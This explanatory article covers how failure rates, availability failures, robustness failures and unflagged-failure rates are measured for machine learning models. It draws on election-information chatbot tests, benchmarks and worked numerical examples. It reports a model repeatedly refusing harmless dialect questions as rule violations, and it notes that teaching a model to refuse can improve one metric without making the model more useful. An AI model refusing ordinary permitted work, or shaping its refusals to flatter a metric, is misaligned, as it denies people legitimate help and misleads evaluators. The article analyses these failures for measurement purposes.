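# Measuring availability and robustness failures of machine learning models with held-out test sets

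## What does a failure rate on a held-out test set measure?

A held-out test set is a collection of examples with known correct answers that developers keep out of a machine learning model's training and use only to measure the model. The failure rate is the share of those examples on which the model fails. Researchers report this rate for image classifiers, language models and agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools). Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, trace the dominance of held-out testing to the success of statistical language processing in the 1990s. Earlier testers also wrote sets of examples that each tested one ability, such as many rewordings of a single sentence.

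The failure rate is calculated from past answers, but people usually use it to predict how often the model will fail on inputs nobody has tried. That prediction holds only under conditions that reports rarely state alongside the percentage. A test of chatbots from autumn 2026 illustrates most of these conditions.

### The voting-logistics test

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned Dewey Digital to test how AI platforms answer voters' questions. The firm tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. It copied the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered every candidate in 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers to voting-logistics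 questions in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

In November 2026, NPR reported the result as 14% and described a dispute about it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that part of the test had used its developer interface, which lets programmers send requests to a model from their own software, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface that ordinary users see. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

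Anthropic's objection is plausible in general. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) ran a separate election test for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, and reached five of their six models through developer interfaces. They warn that these interfaces do not necessarily carry the instructions, content filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. Their result for Claude looks similar, since 36% of its English answers to ordinary voter questions fell short of accurate and complete. But this does not show whether the choice of interface matters, because the result also came through a developer interface and counts incomplete answers as well as wrong ones. The nonprofit's reply is more direct evidence, and it supports the test. A stronger check would be to send the same questions through both interfaces on the same days and compare each pair of answers.

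### Training data, labels and the error rate

Training data are the examples a model learns from. An image classifier might learn from photographs, each paired with the name of the object it shows, while a language model learns mostly from very large amounts of text. An example's label is its correct answer. The label for a photograph of a stop sign is "stop sign", and the label for a question about a state's registration deadline is the deadline itself.

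Labeling open-ended answers takes work. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, researchers wrote a full answer to each ordinary voter question before scoring and checked it against official sources such as secretary of state websites. A language model then flagged possible omissions and errors in each response, and seven analysts assigned the scores by hand. Analysts reviewed a sample of 300 responses a second time to check whether the scoring was consistent.

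Test examples are held back from training because a model can memorize its training data and still fail on new examples. A program that stored every training question with its answer, and replied "November 3" to any other question, would make no errors on its training data. On new questions, it would be right only when the answer happened to be November 3. Real models generalize far better than this program, but they can also memorize, so their error rate tends to be lower on training data than on new data.

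*Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) points out that a chatbot's training stops well before polling day. This holds current election facts out of training, so the model has to get them from web pages that it finds and reads. The October figures therefore describe a model together with its search tool and the web pages of that month.

The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of items, so 278 wrong answers to 2,000 questions would give 13.9%. The tester decides what counts as wrong. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, 12% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions were outdated or inaccurate. Counting incomplete and unclear answers as well raises the figure to 29%. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a wider gap in a test by Forum AI, where nearly 36%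 of the answers about elections contained a factual error and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The tester must also decide how to count refusals, because a model that gives no answer has failed differently from one that gives a false answer.

A benchmark is a published test set with a fixed scoring rule, which many groups use to compare models. A model's accuracy on a benchmark is the share of items it answers correctly. If every item is scored as either right or wrong, the error rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

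### Why a sample can predict future errors

Suppose that a model receives inputs from a fixed source and errs on a randomly chosen input with unknown probability *p*. A tester draws *n* inputs at random from the same source and scores each one 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The expected score of each input is 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*, so the expected total is *np* and the expected error rate is *np*/*n* = *p*. The measured error rate is therefore an unbiased estimate of the model's error rate on future inputs from that source, which means that if the tester repeated the test many times with fresh inputs, the average of the measured rates would approach *p*. The rate measured on any one test set can still be above or below *p*, so the tester uses the data to calculate a confidence interval, a range that shows how far off the measured rate may plausibly be.

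This argument does not work for training data, because training has fitted the model to those items and the expected score of each is no longer *p*. A milder version of the problem arises when developers use test scores to choose among models. If twenty versions of a model each have a true error rate of 10%, and their errors are unrelated, the best-scoring version will make about 5 errors on average on a test of 100 items. A developer who chooses that version and reports its score will report about half its true error rate, even though no test item was in the training data.

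Testers usually list four assumptions behind the estimate: the test items are independent of one another, they come from the same distribution as future inputs, their labels are correct, and the system does not change between test and use.

Whether test items are independent affects the spread of the estimate more than its average. Expected values add up even when items are related, so a test of related items can still be right on average over many repetitions, but any single test may be far off. Suppose a state moves its registration deadline and a chatbot keeps giving the old date. Every question that depends on the deadline then fails, and a hundred such questions provide little more information than one. The voting-logistics test was vulnerable to this problem because races in the same state share voting rules and the chatbots could draw on the same web pages about them.

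Wrong labels shift the average measured failure rate. If a model errs on 10% of inputs and 5% of the labels are wrong, the measured rate can reach 14.5%, because the tester marks correct answers as errors wherever the label is wrong. The measured rate can also be too low, when the model and the answer key share the same mistake. A label about voting rules can be correct when someone writes it and wrong a month later. De la Fuente and colleagues collected their data in mid-June 2026 and caution that answers they scored as accurate may not remain so.

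The assumption that the system stays unchanged is hard to satisfy for commercial chatbots, because their makers may revise them during testing. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would display voting information from its partner Democracy Works, and an October 20 update reported that official voting data had gone live. A sample collected in October could therefore contain answers from before and after the change.

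In *AI and Elections* (2026), the voting-rights group States United reports factual errors in 6.9% of responses from Google AI and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT in September and October 2025. In a second round, in January and February 2026, it found none in 402 responses. But around February 2, Google AI began replacing its written summaries with lists of links, which contain no statements about deadlines that could be false. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists. The second round also covered three states instead of six. Google's change cannot explain the improvement in ChatGPT, which States United regards as real, but the two Google figures come from substantially different products.

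A single round of testing gives the failure rate for the days on which it ran. One way to handle a changing system is to repeat the test, which can show when the system's behavior changed. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost daily for about four months.

### Test inputs and real inputs

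The remaining assumption is that test items and future inputs come from the same distribution. The deployment distribution is how often each kind of input occurs in real use; software engineers call it the operational profile. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports a small part of this distribution for Claude's consumer app. In an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, about 0.51% of US conversations were specifically about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day.

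A change of that size can move an overall error rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a chatbot is wrong on a third of election questions and on 2% of everything else. When election questions make up 0.51% of the total, its overall error rate is 0.0051 × 0.333 + 0.9949 × 0.02, or about 2.2%. When they make up 5%, the rate is 0.05 × 0.333 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 3.6%. A test set built from the October mix would have understated the Election Day error rate by more than a third.

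Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives later. The mix of topics may change, as it did here. The inputs may look different, as when a classifier trained on sharp photographs receives blurred ones. The correct answers to the same questions may also change, as when a legislature rewrites its election law.

The voting-logistics test could not fully reproduce how people use chatbots. Its questions came from autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people type into a search engine. De la Fuente and colleagues note, about their own single-question design, that people talking to a chatbot add personal details and ask follow-up questions. The 14% is best read as the error rate on short, search-style questions about voting in closely contested races. The rate could be higher or lower in a long conversation with a voter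 in a safe district.

Even a test set that perfectly matches the deployment distribution may not cover everything the system is supposed to handle. The stated scope is the set of inputs and conditions that the system's makers specify for it, and it can include inputs that hardly ever occur. A voting assistant's scope might be all fifty states in English and Spanish, even though very few of its users write in Spanish from Vermont. Test coverage is how much of the stated scope, or of the deployment distribution, the test items represent. The nonprofit's four Spanish questions, asked in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, would cover little of this assistant's scope. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked all its questions in both languages but in only ten states, which it chose partly for recent changes in election law, litigation and past controversy. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore say that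 their results reflect higher-risk settings and do not estimate typical performance nationwide.

### What an average can hide

An error rate gives every test item the same weight, so it reveals little about which inputs fail. If each of the seven platforms supplied an equal share of the October answers, the rates for Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT would leave the other four with an average of about 7%, and the overall rate of 13.9% would be close to the rate of almost none of the seven. Errors on rare inputs barely change the rate. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give the example of an image test in which only a few pictures contain people. The rate also ignores severity, since mistaking a person for an animal counts the same as mistaking a cat for a dog. It doesn't distinguish failures that a tester could have foreseen from those that nobody had reason to expect, either. An outdated answer about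 a law that changed last month is easy to anticipate, while a wrong date for Election Day, which Meta's Muse Spark gave in two responses to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, is much harder to predict, but each such answer adds one error to the count.

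## Which outcomes count as availability failures, and which as robustness failures?

A missing answer to a test item is usually called an availability failure, but engineers, security researchers and benchmark designers mean different things by availability, and a test set can measure only some of them.

### Three meanings of availability

Dependability engineers study how far users can rely on a system's service. They define availability as readiness to deliver that service and commonly express it as uptime, the share of total time that the service works. A chatbot that is down for 7.2 hours in a 30-day month (720 hours) is 99% available.

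A test set measures uptime poorly because it samples inputs rather than moments in time. Suppose the 7.2 hours form a single outage. A one-hour test that starts at a random moment has about a 1% chance of overlapping with it. Almost all testers would see no outage and couldn't distinguish this chatbot from one that never goes down, while a few might see most of their calls fail. Measuring uptime requires service logs that cover the whole month, or a monitor that sends a small request every minute.

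Security researchers use the word "availability" differently. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) classify attacks on machine learning by what the attacker violates. An attacker violates integrity by evading detection without disturbing normal operation, and violates availability by compromising functions that legitimate users normally have. In an old example, spammers pad their messages with words that are common in ordinary mail. If developers retrain a spam filter on those messages, it may learn to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam and block mail that people want. With enough of these errors, users lose access to their mail even though the mail server keeps running.

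A tester can partly measure a message filter's availability failures by counting how many legitimate messages in a held-out set it blocks. The tester can't tell from this count whether an attacker caused the errors, and still has to decide how many blocked messages amount to shutting users out.

Attackers can also target speed. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) surveys attacks that force a model into unusually heavy computation, so that it misses deadlines or drains a battery. The survey classes these latency attacks as threats to availability and notes that the prediction may stay correct, so a monitor that only checks answers can miss the attack. An ordinary test set contains no such inputs, so the timeout rate measured on it does not predict how the system would perform under attack.

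In a test set, an availability failure is an item for which the system returns no usable answer in time. The cause may be a refusal, an output cut off at a length limit, a timeout, or a reply in a format the scoring program cannot read. Testers can count these failures directly, but the count also depends on the harness, the software that sends the items and scores the replies.

### Robustness failures and ordinary errors

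An availability failure is visible in a single reply. Identifying a robustness failure takes a comparison between two.

*A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) attributes each failure to a lack of reliability or a lack of robustness. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalog for developers and auditors, similarly treats "reliability in standard cases" and robustness as separate risk areas. It groups both under a broader heading also called reliability, so the word can refer to the whole group or only to standard cases.

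A model lacks reliability when it errs on the ordinary inputs its makers built it for. If *f* is the model and *x* is an input with correct answer *y*, such an error means that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*. The model lacks robustness when it handles *x* correctly but fails once the input or its conditions change in a way that it should withstand. If *x′* is the changed input and *y′* is its correct answer, this means that *f*(*x*) = *y* but *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y′*. Often *y′* is the same as *y*, as when a little noise in a photograph does not change what the photograph shows.

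Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that fails to detect pedestrians because of image noise. If the vehicle's model detects a pedestrian in the clean image but misses the same pedestrian in the noisy one, the miss is a robustness failure. If it misses the pedestrian in both, the miss cannot be attributed to the noise and is an ordinary error. A tester who has only the noisy image cannot tell these cases apart, so testers compute robustness rates from pairs of items.

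The conditions can also change while the input stays the same. A chatbot might give the right registration deadline when its search tool works and an outdated one when the tool is offline. The chatbot's stated scope determines whether it should withstand losing the tool.

An experiment with medical exam questions shows why the definition needs the words "should withstand". In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the licensing exams for eleven health professions in Japan. They tested 20 models on 2,579 questions that refer to images, with and without the images. Removing the image changed the answer of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini from right to wrong on 27.7% of these questions. But many of the images were charts, chemical structures or scans that held information needed for the answer, and a model should not be expected to withstand their removal. The same model answered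 another 4.6% of the questions correctly only without the image. Since the image is part of the normal input, its mistakes with the image on these questions are ordinary errors.

A failure can belong to both categories. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about early voting but refuses the same question when it contains a spelling mistake. The refusal is an availability failure because the chatbot gave no usable answer, and also a robustness failure because a spelling mistake should not have caused it to refuse. A test log should therefore record how the model replied separately from how the input was changed.

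### Refusals, late answers and overzealous filters

A justified refusal fits these definitions awkwardly. When Xun and colleagues removed the images, GPT-5 mini refused to answer 20.3% of the questions and GPT-5 refused 11.2%, typically explaining that the figure was missing. To check whether the models were being overcautious, the researchers asked the refused questions again and told the models to guess. GPT-5 mini was right on 24.5% of its guesses and GPT-5 on 25.0%, close to the rate of about 20% for random guessing, so the models had been right to refuse.

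When a model refuses to answer an unanswerable question, the refusal is a non-answer, but the fault lies with the test item. If a tester includes such questions on purpose, the answer key should say "cannot be answered", and a refusal should score as correct. A refusal should also score as correct when the request is harmful and the system should turn it down. If a question has a known answer and falls inside the stated scope, the tester should count a refusal as an availability failure. For example, a voting assistant that admits it doesn't know a registration deadline has still failed to supply it. The user is usually better off than with a wrong date, which is a good reason to count refusals and wrong answers separately.

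A correct answer that arrives after a set deadline is also an availability failure. Many benchmarks set a deadline only indirectly, through the test harness's timeout, which may be far longer than real users would tolerate. Gu and colleagues call an assistant unusable if it takes thirty seconds to begin responding, but with a two-minute timeout, that delay would not lower its accuracy score. To count late answers, the tester has to record the response time for every item and take the deadline from the system's stated scope.

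Even then, a late reply from a model is not necessarily a failure of the whole system. In Gu and colleagues' example, if an autonomous vehicle perceives a pedestrian one second late, that may be equivalent to not perceiving the pedestrian at all, depending on how far ahead the vehicle plans and on its fallback behavior. A vehicle that slows down whenever perception is late may still have time to stop. Testing the perception model alone can show how many deadlines it misses, but measuring the consequences requires testing the vehicle.

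The three meanings of availability differ most for the spam filter that blocks most legitimate mail. Suppose a tester sends the filter 9,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and it blocks all the spam and 700 of the legitimate messages. The filter returned a readable verdict on every message in time, so the test contains no availability failures. The server's uptime is 100%. The error rate is 700/10,000, or 7%, which may look respectable. But users lose 70% of the mail they want, and if an attacker caused this, a security researcher would call it an availability violation.

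The tester should count these as 700 ordinary errors and report the error rate on legitimate messages separately. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) also treat catching most malicious samples and keeping false alarms on legitimate ones very low as distinct goals in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. The errors would not be robustness failures even if the filter had let the same messages through before its last retraining. They would be what software engineers call a regression, because the model changed while the messages stayed the same.

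### How benchmarks score missing answers

Xun and colleagues use the strictest common rule, counting refusals, unreadable replies, timeouts, server errors and missing results as wrong answers. This keeps the number of scored items the same for every model and prevents a model from raising its accuracy by refusing difficult questions.

Counting refusals as wrong can also distort comparisons between models. GPT-5 mini answered 72.3% of the questions correctly with images and 49.2% without them, an apparent gain of 23.1 percentage points, the largest of any model in the study. But without the images it refused 20.3% of the questions, while most other models almost never refused and sometimes guessed right. Xun and colleagues therefore calculated the gain in two other ways. If GPT-5 mini is assumed to get 24.5% of the refused questions right, its success rate when forced to guess, its accuracy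 without images rises to 49.2% + 20.3% × 0.245, or about 54.2%, and the gain falls to 18.1 points. Leaving out the refused questions reduces the gain to 12.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hardly ever refused, gained 20.4 points, so GPT-5 mini ranks ahead of it when refusals count as wrong but behind it under both alternatives.

Of the three figures, 18.1 is the fairest for comparing GPT-5 mini with models that guess. The strict rule penalizes a sensible refusal more than a blind guess. Leaving out the refused questions favors GPT-5 mini, because it removes many of the questions on which the image mattered most.

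Whether a reply counts as readable depends on the scoring program. Xun and colleagues' program accepts several forms of a multiple-choice answer, including a bare label, the full text of an option and phrases such as "the answer is 3". But it strips out decimal points before comparing digits, so it would read "9.0" as 90 and mark it wrong when the correct answer is 9. The exams ask for whole digits, which limits the effect, but a tester who sees many unreadable or oddly wrong replies should check the program before attributing them to the model. After an update to the program, the researchers' count of GPT-5 mini's refusals rose from 486 to 524.

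*Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) tests 27 language models on Iraqi Arabic and Iraqi civic life, with 190 items per model. The first attempt at each item allows a reply of up to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If the reply is empty or the call fails for a temporary reason, the test harness retries up to twice, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, before counting a failure. Persistent refusals count as failures, and the paper also reports them separately.

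Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused the same seven items in three independent runs, and raising the output limit made no difference. The items asked about everyday Iraqi words and expressions, such as the words for "now" and "good", but Anthropic's interface classed the requests as violating its rules on cyber content. Six of the seven were among the 50 items on understanding dialect, so the model refused 12% of those items. It refused none of the parallel items in standard Arabic, and the other 26 systems refused nothing.

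These refusals are clear availability failures, since the questions are harmless and central to what the benchmark covers. They also suggest a lack of robustness to dialect, although the standard Arabic items are different questions, not matched versions of the dialect ones. Each of the benchmark's five automatically scored parts counts for a fifth of the overall score, so six more correct answers out of 50 would have added 12/5 = 2.4 points, raising the model from 86.4 to 88.8 and from sixteenth place to tenth. A reader who saw only the score might conclude that the model understands Iraqi Arabic poorly, even though it correctly answered nearly all the dialect questions it did not refuse.

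Retries do not catch every fault in a harness. After publishing results for two models, Alseelawi and Aljumaily noticed in their charts scores near zero on one of the two language tracks, including one below what random guessing would achieve. They attributed these scores to technical failure, publicly withdrew both results and retested the models.

### Outputs that hit a length limit

Cut-off outputs are harder to classify because they depend on both the model and the limit the tester sets. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) compared single calls to a model with orchestration, in which several calls draft, criticize or choose among answers. They retried calls after temporary technical faults and malformed replies, but scored any attempt that reached the 120,000-token limit as zero, because they regard a failure to answer within such a generous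 limit as evidence about the model.

The problem was worst for Google's Gemma 4 on 200 chess puzzles. The model hit the limit on 49 puzzles when given only the task, and on 97 when a chain-of-thought prompt also told it to reason step by step. The two rows below lead to opposite conclusions about that prompt, depending on which accuracy column is used. The counts of correct and wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy that Leins and colleagues report.

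| Gemma 4 on 200 chess puzzles | Correct | Wrong | Hit the limit | Accuracy, all puzzles | Accuracy, answered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 67 | 84 | 49 | 33.5% | 44.4% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 62 | 41 | 97 | 31.0% | 60.2% |

The prompt made little difference to accuracy over all puzzles (33.5% and 31.0%), which is the relevant measure for a user who needs a move. The large apparent gain in accuracy over answered puzzles is misleading, because the model answered different puzzles in the two conditions, and those on which it ran out of tokens were probably harder than average. For a user who can turn to another chess program whenever Gemma returns nothing, it also matters that the number of wrong answers fell by half.

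A larger system can still produce a valid answer after one internal call returns nothing, because later calls may supply it. For this reason, Leins and colleagues let two of the orchestrated methods continue after an empty reply. Evaluations should therefore count availability failures at the final output and keep the internal ones in the log for diagnosis.

### Failed calls recorded as decisions

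An agent test can hide missing answers more thoroughly than a list of questions can, because doing nothing is often a legitimate action. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four language-model agents ran the companies in a simulated supply chain and decided how much to order each period. The simulation blocked orders that broke its rules, for instance by exceeding a company's cash, and logged each as a violation. In the first round, it also treated a failed call to a model as an invalid order, so the company ordered nothing that period and the simulation logged a violation that no agent had committed.

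This happened in 22 of 288 decisions for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and in 8 of 288 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. After Amar recorded failed calls separately and ran both models again, each had one real violation in 288 decisions. Nobody could have spotted the failed calls from the orders of zero alone, because both models often chose to order nothing (in 39% to 60% of decisions, depending on the model and scenario).

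The failures also had different causes. GPT-6 Luna's calls failed because they exceeded an account limit of 20 requests a minute. This was a fault in the test setup, and it went away once the harness kept to the limit. DeepSeek's outputs had hit a limit of 4,000 tokens. When Amar raised it to 12,000, failures fell from 22 to 7, and in all seven the model used all 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning without writing an answer. The tight limit therefore caused some of the original failures, and the rest look like a weakness of the model. Amar recommends that testers always distinguish agents that reached a decision from agents that never did, and report the latter separately.

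### One log, four rates

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 items to a model and logs 940 correct answers, 40 wrong answers, 12 refusals, 5 outputs cut off at the length limit and 3 network errors. All items are answerable and within the stated scope. The tester can compute at least four rates from this log.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failures over all items | (40 + 12 + 5 + 3) / 1,000 | 6.0% |
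| Failures without network errors | (40 + 12 + 5) / 997 | 5.7% |
| Wrong answers over answered items | 40 / 980 | 4.1% |
| Non-answers over all items | (12 + 5 + 3) / 1,000 | 2.0% |

The 6.0% follows the rule of Xun and colleagues and measures how often a request ended without a correct answer during the test, for any reason. The 5.7% describes the model better, provided that the network errors came from the tester's connection and were unrelated to the items. If long inputs caused the connection to fail, leaving them out would understate the model's failure rate. Retrying the failed requests is safer when practical. If all three retries returned answers, the failure rate would be between 57/1,000 and 60/1,000, depending on how many were correct.

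The 4.1% measures how far a user can trust an answer the model gives. It is the easiest of the four rates to improve without making the model more useful. If the developer taught the model to refuse 20 of the questions it now gets wrong, the rate would fall to 20/960, or 2.1%, but the model would answer no more questions correctly. The rate over all items would stay at 6.0%, and the non-answer rate would double to 4.0%.

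The rate over all items has the opposite weakness: it rewards guessing. Suppose the model guessed on the 12 questions it had refused and got a quarter of them right, about the success rate of the forced guesses in Xun and colleagues' experiment. Its failure rate would fall from 6.0% to 5.7%, even though the number of wrong answers would rise from 40 to 49. That might be acceptable in a quiz, but it would be worse for voters who act on a wrong registration deadline.

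None of the four rates accounts for late answers. If 25 of the 940 correct answers had arrived after the deadline in the stated scope, the failure rate over all items would be 85/1,000, or 8.5%. The log also contains no robustness failures, because the tester sent each item in only one version. Rewording the questions might correct some of the 40 wrong answers, and adding a spelling mistake might make some of the 940 correct answers wrong.

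## How is an unexpected-failure rate computed?

Researchers use "unexpected failure" broadly to mean any failure on an input inside the stated scope, or more strictly to mean a failure that comes without warning. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) uses the stricter sense and divides a model's errors by confidence. Low-confidence errors are "known unknowns", and high-confidence errors are "unknown unknowns", as when a classifier confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

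An unflagged failure is a wrong answer given without an error message, an abstention or low stated confidence. In the log of 1,000 items, 60 failed, so the unexpected-failure rate in the broad sense is 6.0%. Suppose the model also stated its confidence in each answer, and 30 of the 40 wrong answers came with high confidence. The unflagged-failure rate is then 30/1,000, or 3.0%. This rate excludes the other 10 wrong answers, which carried a warning, and the refusals, cut-off outputs and network errors, which were visible to the user.

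The procedure is the same for both senses:

1. State the system's scope.
2. Write the failure rule before running the test, including the deadline, the treatment of non-answers and the confidence below which an answer counts as flagged.
3. Run the system and log every reply with its response time, its stated confidence and the version of the input.
4. Adjudicate, which means deciding for each item whether the system failed and checking that the answer key is right.
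5. Choose the denominator: all items, answered items, or items that the system handled correctly before a change.
6. Weight the results if the test items and real inputs come in different proportions.
7. Report the rate with its numerator, denominator, failure rule and weights.

### The failure probability

The quantity that this procedure estimates has an exact definition. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, define the probability that a classifier errs on the next random input as

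λ = ∫ *I*(*x*) *Op*(*x*) d*x*

Here *I*(*x*) is the failure indicator, which is 1 if the system fails on input *x* and 0 otherwise. *Op*(*x*) is the operational profile, or deployment distribution, written as a probability density. The integral adds up the probability of all the inputs on which the system fails. If the inputs are discrete, a sum replaces the integral, as in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025). If a model's answers vary from run to run, *I*(*x*) becomes the probability that it fails on *x*.

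Suppose users ask a chatbot only three questions, which make up 70%, 20% and 10% of its traffic, and it fails only on the rarest. Then λ = 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 10%. A test that asks each question once would give an error rate of 33%. In general, if test items come from a distribution *T*(*x*), the expected test error is ∫ *I*(*x*) *T*(*x*) d*x*. This equals λ when *T* and *Op* are the same. Otherwise, the two are equal only if the failing inputs happen to have the same total probability under both distributions.

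Plain test error therefore estimates λ only if the test set matches the data in deployment. Zhao and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold, because developers usually collect data in which every category is well represented. This is reasonable, since they want the model to work on every category and may not know how people will use it.

A test's failure rate also depends on the test's purpose. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes assessment testing, which estimates how often a system fails, from debug testing, which tries to find as many failures as possible. A good debug test produces failures far more often than ordinary use does, so its raw failure rate overstates λ.

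### When confidence warns of failure

The split between 30 unflagged and 10 flagged errors depends on how well the model's confidence tracks its mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this with two main properties, calibration and discrimination.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To score calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and subtract the result from 1. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. To score it, they pair every success with every failure and compute the share of pairs in which the success had the higher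 confidence. Confidence assigned at random would score about 0.5.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. If the model in the log stated 96% confidence in all 980 answers, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, because 940 of them (95.9%) were right. But all 40 wrong answers would go unflagged, because they would have the same confidence as the right ones. If it instead stated 60% for every right answer and 50% for every wrong one, it would be poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 55% would flag all 40 errors and no right answers.

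Real agents fall between these extremes. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers, such as by rebooking flights, and must follow a company's written policy. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a public dashboard, gives results for the 26 airline tasks without known errors. The most accurate agent completes 83.1% of them and scores 0.93 for calibration but only 0.68 for discrimination. Another agent, which completes 80.8%, scores 0.82 and 0.52, so its confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures barely better than chance. Rabanser and colleagues obtained confidence by asking each agent to rate itself after finishing, and another method might give different scores.

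The threshold for "high confidence" changes the count too. The table continues the log with invented numbers.

| Confidence needed to count as unflagged | Wrong answers unflagged | Right answers flagged | Unflagged failures over all items | Wrong answers among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 20 | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| 80% | 30 | 80 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 12 | 340 | 1.2% | 2.0% |

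Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% cuts the unflagged-failure rate by more than half, but the system then flags more than a third of its correct answers. A system that flagged everything would have no unflagged failures, but it would not show which answers need checking. The tester should therefore report how many correct answers were flagged alongside the rate, and fix the threshold before seeing the test results. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose their threshold on a separate set of development images, aiming for the model to accept 80% of its predictions on clean images.

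### Pairs of original and changed inputs

To measure robustness failures, the tester needs two versions of each item and a different denominator. Suppose every item in the log includes a photograph, and the tester runs all 1,000 items again with the photographs blurred.

| | Right when blurred | Failed when blurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 893 | 47 | 940 |
| Failed at first | 10 | 50 | 60 |
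| Total | 903 | 97 | 1,000 |

The robustness-failure rate is 47/940, or 5.0%. By definition, the denominator excludes the 60 items that failed at first. Accuracy falls by only 3.7 points, from 94.0% to 90.3%, because 10 of those 60 items now succeed, partly offsetting the 47 new failures.

Wei and colleagues call the 47 items harmful flips and the 10 items corrections. They show that the fall in accuracy always equals the share of harmful flips minus the share of corrections, here 4.7% − 1.0%. A model with 137 harmful flips and 100 corrections would also lose 3.7 points, although blurring would switch far more of its answers between right and wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by original accuracy. That ratio, here 90.3/94.0 = 0.96, also doesn't show how many items changed in each direction.

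Some of the 47 flips may not be caused by blur, since some models change their answers between identical runs. Running the model again on the original photographs would show how often this happens. When models are compared, a weak model that correctly answers only the easiest 700 items might have a lower robustness-failure rate than a strong model that correctly answers 940, because models are more likely to still answer easy items correctly after blurring. Comparing the two only on items that both answered correctly removes this advantage.

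Blurring can also change confidence in different ways that give the same totals. Wei and colleagues give an example with two images, both classified correctly when clean, with 90% and 60% confidence. After blurring, the model classifies one correctly with 60% confidence and the other wrongly with 80% confidence. The system accepts predictions with at least 80% confidence and flags the rest. If the image that started at 90% stays correct, its prediction is now flagged, and the other image changes from a flagged correct answer to an accepted error. If the image that started at 90% becomes wrong, it changes from an accepted correct answer to an accepted error. In both cases, accuracy falls from 100% to 50% and there is one harmful flip, so distinguishing them requires a log that links the clean and blurred versions of each image.

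Pairs can also guide the search for failures. Wei and colleagues took images that a classifier had recognized when clean and ranked them by its average confidence in the correct class under artificial corruptions. They then photographed the images from a screen and checked which ones the classifier got wrong. Across 44 classifiers, the riskiest 20% of images contained an average of 67% of the failures under mild conditions. If the ranking worked equally well on the 940 items in the log, the riskiest 188 would contain about 31 of the 47 failures, a rate of about 17%. Choosing items this way is efficient for debug testing, but reporting 17% as the robustness-failure rate would overstate that rate more than threefold.

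### Reweighting to deployment

A test set whose mix of inputs differs from real use can still give a useful estimate if the tester knows the real mix. The tester divides the inputs into groups, measures the failure rate λᵢ in each, and weights each rate by the group's share *Op*ᵢ of real use. The estimate is λ = Σ *Op*ᵢ λᵢ, which Zhao and colleagues derive by splitting the integral into cells.

Suppose that a model fails on 1% of clear photographs, 4% of dim ones and 20% of blurred ones.

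| Photographs | Failure rate | Test share | Contribution | Deployment share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Dim | 4% | 15% | 0.6% | 25% | 1.0% |
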